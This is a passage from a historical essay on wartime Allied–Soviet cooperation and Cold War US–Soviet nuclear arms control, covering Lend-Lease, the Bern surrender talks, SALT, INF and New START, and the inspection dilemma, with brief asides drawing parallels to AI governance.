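Roosevelt refused to attach political conditions to Lend-Lease aid because he thought they would get in the way of helping the Russians fight. This was generous, but it also served American interests. The White House's *Sixteenth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* (1944) described everything the administration had done under the act as being for the defence of the United States "and for no other purpose". Harrison points out that the war killed about 15% of the Soviet Union's pre-war population, 0.7% of Britain's and 0.2% of that of the United States, the richest of the three. He sees a division of labour in which the Americans specialised in making equipment and the Soviets in fighting. He notes that this led to resentment, as Russians felt that richer partners were paying them to die and Americans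 felt that they received little thanks.

Both sides later argued about what the aid had achieved. Nikolai Voznesensky, the Soviet planning chief, wrote in 1947 that Allied deliveries of industrial goods came to only about 4% of domestic output. Soviet historians repeated the figure for decades, often as if it covered all aid throughout the war. Harrison considers it misleading and estimates that in 1943 Allied aid made up 14% of the resources available to the Soviet economy.

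About 57% of American Lend-Lease shipments to the Soviet Union, by value, came in the second half of 1943 and in 1944, after the Red Army had won at Moscow, Stalingrad and Kursk. Wynn, in *Lend-Lease*, concludes that the aid came too late to decide the Soviet victory but considerably sped up the German defeat. The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front*, however, credits the aid with tipping the scales in Eastern Europe. Wynn's view fits the dates better. The Red Army stopped the Germans mostly with its own weapons, then advanced to Berlin with American radios, tinned meat and hundreds of thousands of trucks and jeeps.

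Harrison adds that aid in one form can free resources for another use. American rations for soldiers, for example, left more Soviet grain for factory workers. Harrison suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that about half of the extra resources went to defence and the rest kept civilians alive and machinery in repair. He thinks that without the aid the Soviet Union might have fought Germany only to a stalemate. No one could have said clearly whether Moscow was diverting aid from the war, because feeding workers was also part of the war effort.

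### Pledges and unconditional surrender

On 12 July 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that had been one of Stalin's first requests. They promised to help each other against Germany and not to negotiate an armistice or peace without the other's consent. On 1 January 1942 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and twenty-three other countries signed a declaration containing a similar pledge, which Britain and the Soviet Union repeated in a twenty-year treaty in May 1942. During the treaty talks Stalin wanted Britain to recognise the Soviet frontiers of June 1941, including the gains from his pact with Hitler, but he dropped the demand when Britain resisted and the German army was advancing again.

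These promises not to make a separate peace did little to reassure the allies. Britain, France and Russia had exchanged the same pledge in September 1914, and Lenin had ignored it. The demand for unconditional surrender, which Roosevelt announced after meeting Churchill at Casablanca in January 1943, went further by ruling out negotiation. An ally that even began to discuss any terms with Germany would be breaking a public commitment. Stalin had not been at Casablanca, but he used the phrase in his May Day order that year. At Tehran he still doubted the tactic, because leaving the Germans ignorant of their fate might make them fight harder.

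The three governments then drew up documents to put the slogan into effect. Winant, Strang and Gusev (1944), the American, British and Soviet members of a joint commission in London, sent their governments a draft surrender document for Germany in July 1944. The Office of the Historian's *Agreements prepared in the European Advisory Commission* lists a protocol on the occupation zones that they signed that September. They settled less about what would happen next. A record from the Office of the Historian shows that in March 1945 John McCloy, the US assistant secretary of war, worried that Allied commanders had no firm plan if Germany collapsed early.

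### Separate fronts

The allies avoided most of the problems of a joint command because the Red Army fought more than a thousand kilometres from British and American forces. The British and Americans set up a combined staff and merged their high commands in the west, while the Red Army took orders only from Moscow. The two sides mainly needed to coordinate the timing of their offensives.

Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill met together only twice, at Tehran in late 1943 and at Yalta in February 1945, although Churchill also went to Moscow in 1942 and 1944. At Tehran they agreed on the landing in France and a Soviet offensive to support it, and Stalin agreed to join the war against Japan after Germany's defeat. The Allies landed on 6 June 1944, and about two weeks later the Red Army attacked in Belarus and destroyed most of a German army group.

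The Allies continued to coordinate during the German attack in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. On 15 January 1945 Stalin told Roosevelt that the new Soviet offensive would force the Germans to divide their reserves and so relieve the Allies in the west. Their letters appear in a Soviet edition, Stalin's *Correspondence between the Chairman of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (online edition, 2010).

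Stalin was much less accommodating when Americans wanted to enter territory that the Red Army held. In March 1945 Roosevelt asked for ten American aircraft to collect freed prisoners of war in Poland. Stalin replied that there was no need for them. Roosevelt pointed out that his government had met each of Stalin's requests and asked him to meet this one. Stalin refused again, saying that his commanders did not want "odd officers" around who would need looking after. Americans who travelled freely in Poland would have seen how he was running it, so the distance between the armies helped the alliance until they met in the middle of Europe.

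### The second front and the convoys

From July 1941 Stalin asked Britain to open a second front in France, to draw German divisions away from the eastern front. In June 1942 the Americans and Soviets announced that they had reached full understanding on the urgent task of creating a second front that year. Churchill had privately given Molotov a note saying he could promise nothing, and in August he flew to Moscow to tell Stalin there would be no landing in 1942. The following spring he and Roosevelt postponed the landing again, to May 1944. Stalin answered in June 1943 that his confidence in his allies was at stake, and compared his armies' enormous sacrifices with their modest losses. He also recalled his ambassadors from London and Washington.

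In July 1942 German aircraft and submarines sank 24 merchant ships of convoy PQ-17 after the Admiralty had ordered it to scatter, and Britain suspended its Arctic convoys to the Soviet Union. The Defense Media Network's *Lend-Lease to Russia* quotes Churchill telling Roosevelt, "My persistent anxiety is Russia". Britain suspended the convoys again from March to November 1943. Soviet historians whom Harrison cites accused the Allies of using landings they never intended to make as an excuse for late and incomplete deliveries.

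Churchill and Roosevelt had sound military reasons for delaying a landing in France. They lacked landing craft, German submarines threatened the Atlantic crossing until the spring of 1943, and a raid on Dieppe in August 1942 had lost more than half of the troops who went ashore. But John Grigg argued in *1943: The Victory That Never Was* (1980) that a landing in 1943 was possible, and that the Mediterranean campaign took the resources it needed. His case is hard to test. Even if the delay was an honest mistake, Stalin had no way to tell it from a decision to let Soviet soldiers die in place of British and American ones. Either way, the Red Army carried the greater burden of the fighting while the delay lasted.

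The United States partly made up for the delay by sending supplies to the Soviet Union. According to the Foreign Economic Administration's *Status of the Soviet Aid Program as of May 31, 1944* (1944), shipments over the previous eleven months were 28% above the promised amount.

### The peace feelers of 1943

Moscow reportedly explored a separate peace that year. Peter Kleist, who worked for Ribbentrop, wrote after the war that a businessman named Edgar Clauss had approached him in Stockholm. Clauss claimed to speak for people at the Soviet legation and to know that Stalin would make peace if Germany gave up its conquests. Kleist says he reported this to Berlin and that Hitler would not pursue it.

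This evidence is poor. Kleist had an interest in making himself seem important, Clauss may have been inventing his contacts, and no known Soviet document shows that Stalin authorised an offer. Vojtech Mastny nevertheless took the contacts seriously in "Stalin and the Prospects of a Separate Peace in World War II" (1972), because they coincided with Stalin's anger about the second front. Roberts, in *Stalin's Wars* (2006), finds it implausible that Stalin wanted to bargain after winning at Stalingrad. HistClo's *World War II campaigns*, an amateur history site, suggests that the debate has lasted partly because Stalin suppressed the record. Missing records are not evidence of an offer, though, and the contacts could also have been a way to frighten London and Washington into opening a second front sooner.

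The rumours had effects even if they were unfounded. In February 1943 the US Army began trying to decipher Soviet diplomatic cables, reportedly because an intelligence chief had heard that Stalin and Hitler might make peace. According to HistClo, which cites a biography of Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, Hopkins pressed for full-scale aid in 1943 to convince Stalin that the West was committed.

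### Katyn and Warsaw

In April 1943 Germany announced that its troops had found the bodies of thousands of Polish officers in the forest of Katyn, near Smolensk, and accused the Soviet Union of shooting them. Stalin's secret police had in fact killed about 22,000 Polish prisoners there and elsewhere in 1940. When the Polish government in exile in London asked the Red Cross to investigate, Stalin accused it of helping Hitler and broke off relations with it.

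Hitler's propaganda chief, Joseph Goebbels, hoped the mass graves at Katyn would split the alliance, but they did not. Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, reported that the evidence pointed to Soviet guilt. Churchill sent the report to Roosevelt, and neither published it. They needed the Red Army, so they left the Polish government to bear the consequences. Moscow did not admit the killings until 1990.

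The Polish Home Army rose against the Germans in Warsaw on 1 August 1944, as Soviet troops approached the city. The Red Army did not come to its aid, and the Germans crushed the rising after 63 days, killing perhaps 150,000 or more civilians. Soviet commanders had good military reasons to halt, because their troops were tired after a long advance and a German counter-attack had driven back their tanks east of the city. Those reasons do not explain why Stalin, who called the leaders of the rising criminals, refused for weeks to let Western aircraft land on Soviet airfields after dropping supplies to the rebels. He relented in September, too late to save the rising, and most of the one large American drop fell into German hands.

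The Warsaw rising shows that Stalin would accept a longer German hold on the city to be rid of Poles who opposed him. It also shows how little his allies would risk over it. Churchill suggested sending supply aircraft without Soviet permission, but Roosevelt declined because he wanted Soviet cooperation elsewhere, including bases for the war against Japan.

### The Bern talks

In late February 1945 an Italian industrialist told American intelligence in Switzerland that German officials in Italy were looking for a way to surrender. One of them, Karl Wolff, the senior SS general in Italy, met the American intelligence officer Allen Dulles in Zurich on 8 March. Washington and London told Moscow a few days later, and Molotov asked to send Soviet officers. The Americans refused to have them at the meetings in Switzerland but offered to include them at Caserta, in Italy, if a surrender was ready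 to sign. On 16 March Molotov demanded that the contacts stop.

*Memorandum by Mr. Charles E. Bohlen, Assistant to the Secretary of State* (Bohlen, 1945) records that Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief military adviser, had a sentence removed from a reply drafted by the British. The sentence expressed the hope that Moscow would not press its demand, and Leahy objected that it might suggest the Soviet government could decide whether the contacts went on.

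Roosevelt and Stalin then argued for three weeks about the Allied contacts with German officers in Italy, in letters reprinted in *Operation Sunrise Crossword* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). Roosevelt wrote that no negotiations had taken place and that the Allies were only arranging to meet officers who might surrender their troops. He compared the situation to a German flag of truce at Königsberg, where the Red Army would surely accept a surrender on the spot. Stalin replied that the Germans at Königsberg were encircled, whereas those in Italy could open their front to the Allies and send troops east. He said three divisions had already gone. On 3 April he claimed the talks had ended in a deal: the Germans would let the Western armies through in return for easier terms. Roosevelt answered that he felt "bitter resentment" towards whoever had told Stalin this.

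Stalin's central charge was false, since no such deal existed. But Roosevelt was not candid. In the letter that Moscow received on 25 March, he said that attempts to arrange a meeting with German officers had failed, although two Allied generals had met Wolff at Ascona six days earlier. He also wrote that the last of the three divisions had begun to leave more than two weeks before anyone heard of a possible surrender. But intelligence reports sent to him in February, printed in the CIA's *Memoranda for the President*, had described a German field marshal in Italy as willing to surrender in return for concessions. Roosevelt was probably right that the talks had not caused the troop movements, but he overstated how new the idea of a surrender was.

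Historians have blamed Stalin more than Roosevelt. *German Offers to Surrender in Italy; and Startling Soviet Mistrust*, a chapter by the American historian Herbert Feis, treats the affair as evidence that suspicion had warped Stalin's mind. But his suspicion had some basis. As he pointed out, the Germans were giving up cities in the west with little resistance while fighting for a minor railway station in Czechoslovakia. They preferred to surrender to the Americans, chiefly because they feared what the Red Army would do to them. This could look like the result of a bargain even though no one in the West had made one.

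The same letters show how mistrust affected routine intelligence sharing. In February General Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, had warned Moscow of two German attacks, but the main attack came elsewhere. Stalin cited this as proof that his own informants were better. The Soviet chief of staff, Aleksei Antonov, took a milder view. He suggested that German sources had fooled both sides and asked Marshall to keep sending reports.

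Roosevelt thought that the Germans might have made the approach purely to create distrust, and told Stalin that if so, Stalin's letter proved they had partly succeeded. Roosevelt's last message reached Moscow on 13 April, the day after he died, and called the affair a minor misunderstanding. His ambassador, Averell Harriman, had asked him to delete "minor", but he had refused. A Soviet general was present when the Germans in Italy signed the surrender on 29 April. It took effect six days before the surrender at Reims that ended the war in Europe. The Western allies had gained very little by keeping Soviet officers away in March, although Dulles had reason to fear that Wolff would not come if they were present. An enemy using an AI that could imitate an official's messages could start a similar quarrel without sending a real general.

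### Secrets, and how far cooperation went

Britain and the United States built the atomic bomb together and did not tell their Soviet ally. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to inform Stalin before the bomb was ready, warning that Stalin would otherwise see it as a threat and start an arms race. In September they decided to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died, first mentioned the weapon to Stalin on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first test. He said that it was new and had unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic.

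Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb project because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had been passing him details from inside it. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Kim Philby, who ran British counter-espionage against the Soviet Union from 1944, was himself a Soviet agent. Britain also hid from Moscow that it was reading German ciphers and sent the contents in disguised form, but John Cairncross gave the Soviets some of the original decrypts. The secrecy therefore failed to protect the bomb, and Stalin learned from it that his allies meant to keep the bomb from him. They discovered the extent of his spying only after the war, so at the time it damaged their trust less than their secrecy damaged his.

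The allies met the first of the five levels, with the large exception of their dealings over Poland. After June 1941, none of them attacked another or made a deal with Hitler at another's expense. They warned each other of German plans, though the warnings were sometimes wrong and Stalin did not always believe them. They mostly fought in parallel, with each side running its own front, but they acted on joint plans at a few points. British and Soviet troops invaded Iran together in August 1941 to open a supply route, the annual Lend-Lease agreements set out what the West would send, and the offensives of June 1944 followed the agreement at Tehran.

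The Soviet Union and its Western allies barely reached the fifth level of cooperation. The Americans gave Moscow advanced equipment but withheld their most important weapon, the atomic bomb, and got little information in return. Neither side put its units under the other's command. Britain and the United States did share secrets and command with each other against the same enemy, so the weak point was trust between Moscow and the West. The threat from Hitler was grave enough to make the rivals fight on the same side, but it did not make them share control.

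### The break-up, 1945–1947

The alliance ended gradually. Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union stopped abruptly on 12 May 1945, four days after Germany's surrender, then resumed until September. Harrison records that Moscow asked for American loans three times, and that Washington did not reply to the last request, in August 1945, and later said it had lost it. Prosecutors from all three countries worked together at the Nuremberg trial until October 1946, and in February 1947 their governments signed peace treaties with Italy and four other former German allies. By then they had quarrelled over Iran, Turkey and German reparations. In March 1947 Truman promised support to countries resisting communist pressure, and that December the foreign ministers ended a conference on Germany without agreement.

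The defeat of Germany and Japan removed a reason for Britain and the United States to put up with their quarrel with Moscow, but it did not cause the quarrel. The arguments grew worse in early 1945, when everyone could see that Germany was losing. In May, Churchill had his planners study a surprise attack on Soviet forces, with help from rearmed German soldiers, and they advised that it would probably lead to a long and doubtful war. Washington held back for a time because American commanders wanted Soviet help against Japan. That need ended in August 1945, when the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack brought about Japan's surrender. Britain and the United States remained allies after losing the same enemies, so the quarrel with Moscow must have had another cause.

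Much of the mistrust concerned Poland. In December 1944 Stalin complained that agents of the London Poles were murdering his soldiers. He wrote to Roosevelt on 7 April 1945 that enemies had twice in thirty years used Polish territory to invade Russia, and that he would therefore insist on a friendly government there. Britain had gone to war over Poland in 1939, and Roosevelt had millions of Polish-American voters to consider. At Yalta the three leaders agreed to reorganise the communist-led government and hold free elections, but left the method vague. Truman and Churchill told Stalin in April that the real issue was whether the Warsaw government could veto the Poles whom the allies wanted to consult. According to a dispatch of 3 April, published by the Office of the Historian, Molotov reported that the Warsaw government objected to every additional candidate from London except one.

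The two sides may sincerely have understood Yalta differently. Another American telegram, sent three days later and published by the Office of the Historian, suggested that Stalin and Molotov might have taken the West's acceptance of general wording as acceptance of their policy. Earlier dealings gave them some reason to think so. Churchill had agreed with Stalin in October 1944 on percentages of influence in the Balkans, and Stalin largely kept out of Greece when British troops fought communists there that winter. The Western allies had also given Moscow little say in running Italy, and Harriman asked for more than they had allowed Stalin there when he demanded three-power consultation over Romania in March 1945, in *The American Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the People’s Commissar*. At the Potsdam conference that summer, according to a record from the Office of the Historian,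 Stalin complained that the West treated Italy well and the countries under Soviet occupation like lepers.

Historians differ over how much room for compromise there was. Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), emphasises American fears and ambitions, and describes Soviet policy as often cautious outside the areas the Red Army held. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), argues that a cold war was inevitable under Stalin, because he could feel secure only by making others insecure. Roberts believes that Stalin wanted the alliance to continue, provided he kept a belt of friendly states. Even if Roberts is right, the alliance could not have survived that condition, since freely elected governments in Poland and Romania would probably have been hostile to Moscow.

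Others blame the alliance's breakdown on Roosevelt's death. Frank Costigliola, in *Roosevelt's Lost Alliances* (2012), argues that Roosevelt's personal skill held the three leaders together and that his successors lacked it. Arthur Schlesinger, in his foreword to *My Dear Mr. Stalin* (2005), an edition of Roosevelt's correspondence with Stalin, argues that Roosevelt could influence Stalin to the end. Truman was blunter, and he scolded Molotov over Poland eleven days after taking office. But when he and Churchill wrote to Stalin about Poland in April, they defended Roosevelt's position and quoted his letter of 1 April. Britain's new Labour government was no softer towards Moscow than Churchill had been. Roosevelt might have kept relations polite for longer, and perhaps delayed the break by a year or two, but he had already refused to accept the Polish government that Stalin was determined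 to keep.

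## Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union

### An interest that enemies share

After Germany's defeat, no third power threatened both the United States and the Soviet Union. Instead, they came to share the danger of a war they might start themselves. By the early 1960s, each could have killed tens of millions of the other's people within hours.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that two hostile governments could agree on measures against a war neither wanted, because both would lose from it, without settling any of their quarrels. They counted as arms control any "military cooperation between potential enemies" that makes war less likely, limits its violence or lowers the cost of preparing for it.

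Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had described how such a war might begin. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Two governments are in this position if each could destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first.

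A country whose missiles are hidden in submarines can wait out a false alarm because it could still retaliate after an attack. Its rival then has less reason to fear that it will launch in a panic. Schelling and Halperin therefore accepted that a good arms control agreement might leave arsenals as large as before, or even larger.

### After the Cuban crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 nearly produced a war of this kind. On 27 October the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane lost his way near the North Pole and strayed over the Soviet Far East, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The next day Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, pointed out to President John F. Kennedy that Moscow could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The two men had no quick way to clear up such a mistake. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington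 in full. Two days later he had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, to avoid another delay.

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line known as the hotline. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones, so that leaders would have a written text and time to translate it. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages on it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why.

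In August 1963, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. Washington had wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, but Khrushchev, who regarded inspectors as spies, had offered no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which let them do without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out hundreds of tests underground, so the treaty protected people from radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

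### Restraining third parties

Kennedy also hoped to work with the Soviet Union against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating the test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000) that Khrushchev showed no interest, although he was quarrelling openly with Beijing at the time. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

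Washington and Moscow found it easier to agree on rules for other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and commits all other members not to acquire them. The two superpowers did most of the drafting, and put identical drafts before a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Moscow's greatest worry was a West German bomb. For several years Washington had promoted a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews of mixed nationality, which would have given West Germany a share in handling the missiles. Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed this, and agreement became possible only after the Americans dropped the plan.

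In "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the regime as collusion between the superpowers, each of which held back its own allies and neutral countries. Neither had to trust the other much, because both would lose influence if many countries had the bomb, and international inspectors would visit other countries' reactors rather than the superpowers'.

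This shared interest could lead to fairly close cooperation. In August 1977 Soviet satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington and asked for help in stopping the test. Within weeks, the Americans had confirmed the finding and joined several allies in putting pressure on South Africa. South Africa abandoned the site but went on to build six bombs in secret.

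### Missiles, defences and ships

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. The Soviet delegation was so secretive that the Americans often had to supply the figures for Soviet weapons. John Newhouse writes in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss such details in front of Soviet civilians.

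The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. One, an interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads. Over the 1970s, the number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled, and the Soviet number grew even faster.

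The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against ballistic missiles. Each country could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, a limit they lowered to one site in 1974. A rival can respond to a defence by building more missiles to get through it. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might also stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so building one could look like preparation to strike first. Each government left itself open to retaliation, which gave the other some assurance that it would not start a war.

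Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side checked the other with satellites and other means of its own, promised not to interfere with them, and could take complaints to a joint commission. The two sides could count missile silos and submarines under construction by satellite, so they chose to limit those.

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided, as the American destroyer *Walker* did with two Soviet ships on successive days in May 1967. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not aim guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. According to David Winkler's history *Cold War at Sea* (2000), dangerous encounters became less common. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped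 two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters, where the agreement did not apply.

### Inspectors on site

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because finding even one missile proves a violation.

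The treaty still required much more openness than SALT. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray large missile containers, because the first stage of a permitted missile made there closely resembled that of a banned one.

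For years, American officials demanded the right to inspect almost any site in the Soviet Union, partly because they believed Moscow would refuse. When Gorbachev was willing to accept very intrusive inspections in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet officers would have the same rights in America, and Washington reduced its demands.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, extended inspection to long-range weapons. It allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START, its 2010 successor, allowed 18, but many of these gathered information that had previously taken two visits. There were also fewer sites to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group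 that supported New START, counted 35 in Russia under that treaty, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START I.

| Agreement | Limit on launchers and bombers | Limit on warheads | Short-notice inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | 1,710 missile launchers for the US, 2,358 for the USSR; bombers unlimited | None | None |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 | No overall limit | None |
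| START I (1991) | 1,600 each | 6,000 each | 28 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | None | 2,200 each | None of its own |
| New START (2010) | 800 each, of which 700 deployed | 1,550 each, deployed | 18 |

The warhead figures for START I and New START measure different things. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on the number of warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, New START limited the deployed warheads themselves, and inspectors could look at a missile and count its warheads.

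### Sharing ways to prevent unauthorised use

A nuclear war might also begin if an officer fired a weapon without orders. In the early 1960s the United States started fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. American officials realised they would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

The best-documented American step to encourage the Soviet Union to guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons was a public speech. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American effort to an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and suggested that the Soviet Union would do well to make a similar one. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver discuss the speech in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), their history of the locks designed to prevent such use. By speaking in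 public, McNaughton could pass on the idea without revealing a design or asking Moscow to admit a weakness.

Soviet engineers later fitted weapons with locks too, but this does not prove that they took the idea from Washington. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to want locks anyway. They had always worried about their officers' loyalty, and during the Cuban crisis Khrushchev could control the short-range nuclear weapons on the island only by sending orders not to use them.

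In the agreement on nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards as it thought necessary. Each also promised to tell the other at once of an accident or unauthorised act that could lead to a nuclear explosion, or of unidentified objects on its warning screens if these could create a risk of war. Some accounts say that Washington offered Moscow the technology itself that year, but the agreement contains no such offer. The evidence therefore supports a transfer of ideas, but not of equipment.

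"Keep Your Enemies Safer" (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) explains why rivals might share ideas for safeguarding nuclear weapons more easily than equipment. One side can describe a simple safeguard in a lecture, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together, often on the weapons themselves, which risks revealing how each side's weapons work. The United States did give Russia equipment for protecting warheads in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Americans had begun to fear Russia's weakness more than its strength.

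The promise to warn had limits. In November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed exercise data into them. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain of the danger, apparently after learning of the error from the press. The American government considered the false alarm an internal matter. The United States and China would face the same temptation to keep quiet about their own failures when using the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026.

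### The monitoring dilemma

Arms races waste money that both sides could spend on something else, yet states seldom agree to limit them. Coe and Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that an agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but the same monitoring may show an attacker where a country's weapons are and how to destroy them.

Suppose that an arms race leaves each of two states with 0, and that an agreement which both keep is worth 20 to each. A state that cheats without being caught gets 40. If inspectors catch it, the agreement ends and it gets 0. Let *d* be the probability that they catch a cheat. Cheating is then worth 40(1 − *d*), and a state will keep the agreement only if

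20 ≥ 40(1 − *d*)

Inspectors must therefore catch at least half of all cheating. But what they see also makes the inspected state easier to attack, whether or not it is cheating. The resulting loss of security is *vd*, where *v* measures how useful the information is to an attacker and *d* is the share of cheating that inspectors catch. If *v* is 30, inspections that catch half of all cheating reduce security by 15. The agreement is still worth 5 to each state, so both sign.

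If *v* is 50, the same inspections do damage of 25, more than the 20 that the agreement saves, so neither state signs. Lighter inspections, with *d* at 0.3, would reduce the damage to 15. But before subtracting that damage, a state would then gain 28 by cheating and only 20 by keeping the agreement, so neither could trust the other. Once *v* is above 40, no level of inspection both deters cheating and does less damage than the agreement saves, even though each state would be 20 better off under an agreement that it could trust without inspectors.

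Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The clearest case is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein suspected that United Nations inspectors were helping the United States find targets. American intelligence had in fact used the inspections.

The superpowers could reach agreements where inspections did little to weaken the inspected country's security (where *v* was low). For example, counting submarines in port does not tell an enemy where they will be at sea. Negotiators also found ways to lower *v*. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like. New START also required each side to share flight data from at most five missile tests a year, whereas START I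 had required nearly all flight-test data.

The dilemma explains the superpowers' agreements better than it explains which weapons they didn't limit. They often declined to limit a weapon because one side was ahead in it and wanted to keep its lead. Some agreements also took effect without inspections, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a vast scale. Still, the dilemma would probably be severe for AI, because an inspector might have to examine the same model files that a rival would want to copy.

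### Arms control as competition

In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian of strategy John Maurer shows that several of President Richard Nixon's officials, above all Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, wanted SALT in order to compete better with the Soviet Union. In 1969 the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and Congress was unwilling to pay for a larger American force. A freeze on launchers would limit the Soviet Union where it was gaining. The United States could put its money into accuracy, multiple warheads, and new submarines and bombers, where it expected to do well. Laird backed the 1972 agreements while pressing Congress to fund new weapons.

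Maurer's reading fits the interim agreement well, since the agreement limited launchers but not the American lead in multiple warheads. The ABM Treaty is harder to explain this way, because Soviet leaders feared that American engineers would win a race in missile defence. Maurer's reading can still account for the treaty, because the Senate had approved the American system in 1969 only on the vice-president's casting vote, and Washington may have traded away something it expected to lose.

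Maurer's emphasis on competition does not explain the hotline or the Incidents at Sea Agreement at all. Neither side gained an advantage over the other from the hotline or from fewer collisions at sea, and both kept these arrangements going when relations were at their worst. Schelling and Halperin's idea of a shared interest explains such measures better, while competition explains much of what the superpowers chose to limit and when. Both motives could also support the same treaty. Nixon, for example, needed the votes of people who wanted to end the arms race as well as those who wanted to win it.

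Maurer's account is encouraging for rivals who must cooperate, because each government can sign for selfish reasons and an agreement can last as long as both believe they compete better inside it than outside. But it also means that a treaty will be at risk as soon as one side stops believing this.

### Why agreements broke down

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Carter protested over the hotline, which Johnson had earlier used to reassure Kosygin. Brezhnev gave a misleading reply, saying that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. The invasion had not changed either country's missiles, but it had made it politically impossible for Carter to defend an agreement with Moscow, and in January 1980 he asked the Senate to put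 the treaty aside. Both countries nevertheless said that they would respect its limits, and largely did so until the United States exceeded them in November 1986.

Soviet cheating did less damage than might be expected. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. The Americans had detected the violation without inspectors, but Moscow admitted it only after six years and a change of leadership.

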